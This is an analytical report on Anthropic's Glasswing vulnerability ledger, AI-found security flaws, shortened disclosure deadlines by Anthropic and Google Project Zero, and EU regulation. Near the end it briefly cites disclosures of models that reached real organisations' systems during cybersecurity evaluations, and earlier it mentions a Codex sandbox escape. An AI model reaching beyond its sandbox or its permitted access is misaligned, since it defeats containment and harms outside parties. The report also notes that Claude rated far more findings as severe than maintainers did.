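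Nearly five months after Project Glasswing began, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 2,736 entries in the ledger out of 26,153 claimed findings (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Only 202 entries were marked "fixed", and 245 were marked "withdrawn". Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

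Garrity also found that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, more than twice the number in the ledger, and that the separate lists of CVEs didn't match the main one. He suspects that Anthropic used AI to compile the ledger and didn't review it enough.

His doubts about accuracy are less convincing. He argues that a ledger with more withdrawn findings than fixed ones is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. But under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry also becomes "withdrawn" when someone edits its details and it gets a new hash, so a withdrawal needn't mean a false alarm. The definitions also count duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix as true positives, so the 91.4% overstates the share of findings that are new flaws needing repair.

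An example from outside Anthropic supports Garrity's caution. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a confirmed vulnerability.

In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, after finding many duplicates. The correction is a good sign for the ledger, but it also shows how much duplicates can inflate a raw count when models produce the findings. By the end of November, the programme covered 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger covers only open-source software, so outsiders can't use it to check the 18,000 internal fixes.

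### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, both announced that they would shorten the 90 days they give developers before publishing a flaw.

| | Anthropic, for flaws that Claude finds | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Current deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| Next deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, from 1 January 2027 | 60 days from 2 February 2027 |
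| Later deadline | None announced | 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Extra time | Up to 14 days if a fix is making progress | Rarely, for hardware flaws |
| Full details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | On the original deadline |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds safeguards for maintainers. A human researcher confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator.

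Both teams give much the same reason. A long private period made sense when nobody else was likely to find the flaw before it was fixed. In a post quoted by ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic now says that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another".

Some evidence supports this. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's bug bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though it doesn't say how much the total number of reports has grown. NOVA's results are more mixed. Only 85 of its 14,090 findings (0.6%) matched flaws in the public record. But most of those 85 became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, so when two searches did find the same flaw, they usually found it at around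 the same time. Overlap is probably much more common in popular programs, such as the leading coding agents, than in the thousands of projects that NOVA searched.

Project Zero has two more reasons, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Models can now turn a patch into a working attack so quickly that the team treats the time between the two as zero. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. The first reason strengthens the case against silent fixes.

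Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about severity. Project Zero uses one deadline for every flaw, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Anthropic's approach makes sense too, because expected harm depends on damage as well as likelihood, and a team with limited time should fix the most damaging flaws first.

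Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, or push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up". This objection is strong where volunteers maintain the software, but weaker for the makers of coding agents, which have paid staff and, in Claude Code's case, automatic updates.

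Even so, those companies would miss some of the new deadlines. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others, but SneakPeek is a useful comparison because Anthropic rated it high severity. Its final fix took 44 days, the 30 days plus the 14-day extension that Anthropic now offers other developers. OpenAI had listed no fix for the Codex sandbox escape 63 days after the report. Both companies have fixed other flaws much faster, so 30 days seems demanding but achievable for a well-funded developer that accepts a report promptly.

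### Pressure from law and customers

European law will soon make some of this work compulsory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers "products with digital elements", which include software. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users.

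A coding agent that a company supplies for use on a laptop appears to fit the definition, but a service that runs entirely in the cloud may not. The reporting duties apply only under narrow conditions, which few published flaws in coding agents are known to have met. The broader duties, due to apply from 11 December 2027, could matter more. They require manufacturers to test their products' security regularly and to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix. The publication requirement would make it harder to justify fixing a flaw without telling users, as in the case Guan criticised.

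Developers also have reason to test whether they can contain their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and an earlier OpenAI disclosure describe models that reached real organisations' systems during evaluations in 2026.

Commercial pressure is harder to document. Amodei argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and sometimes customers push its competitors to follow. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he says less about customers. In Echo's July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior security leaders in the US, 37% said the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was that they detected more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to make detection or scanning their next investment. Echo sells software security products, so it has an interest in the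 results. But buyers who already have more vulnerabilities than they can fix would probably care more about how quickly a coding agent's maker ships working fixes than about how many flaws its audits find.
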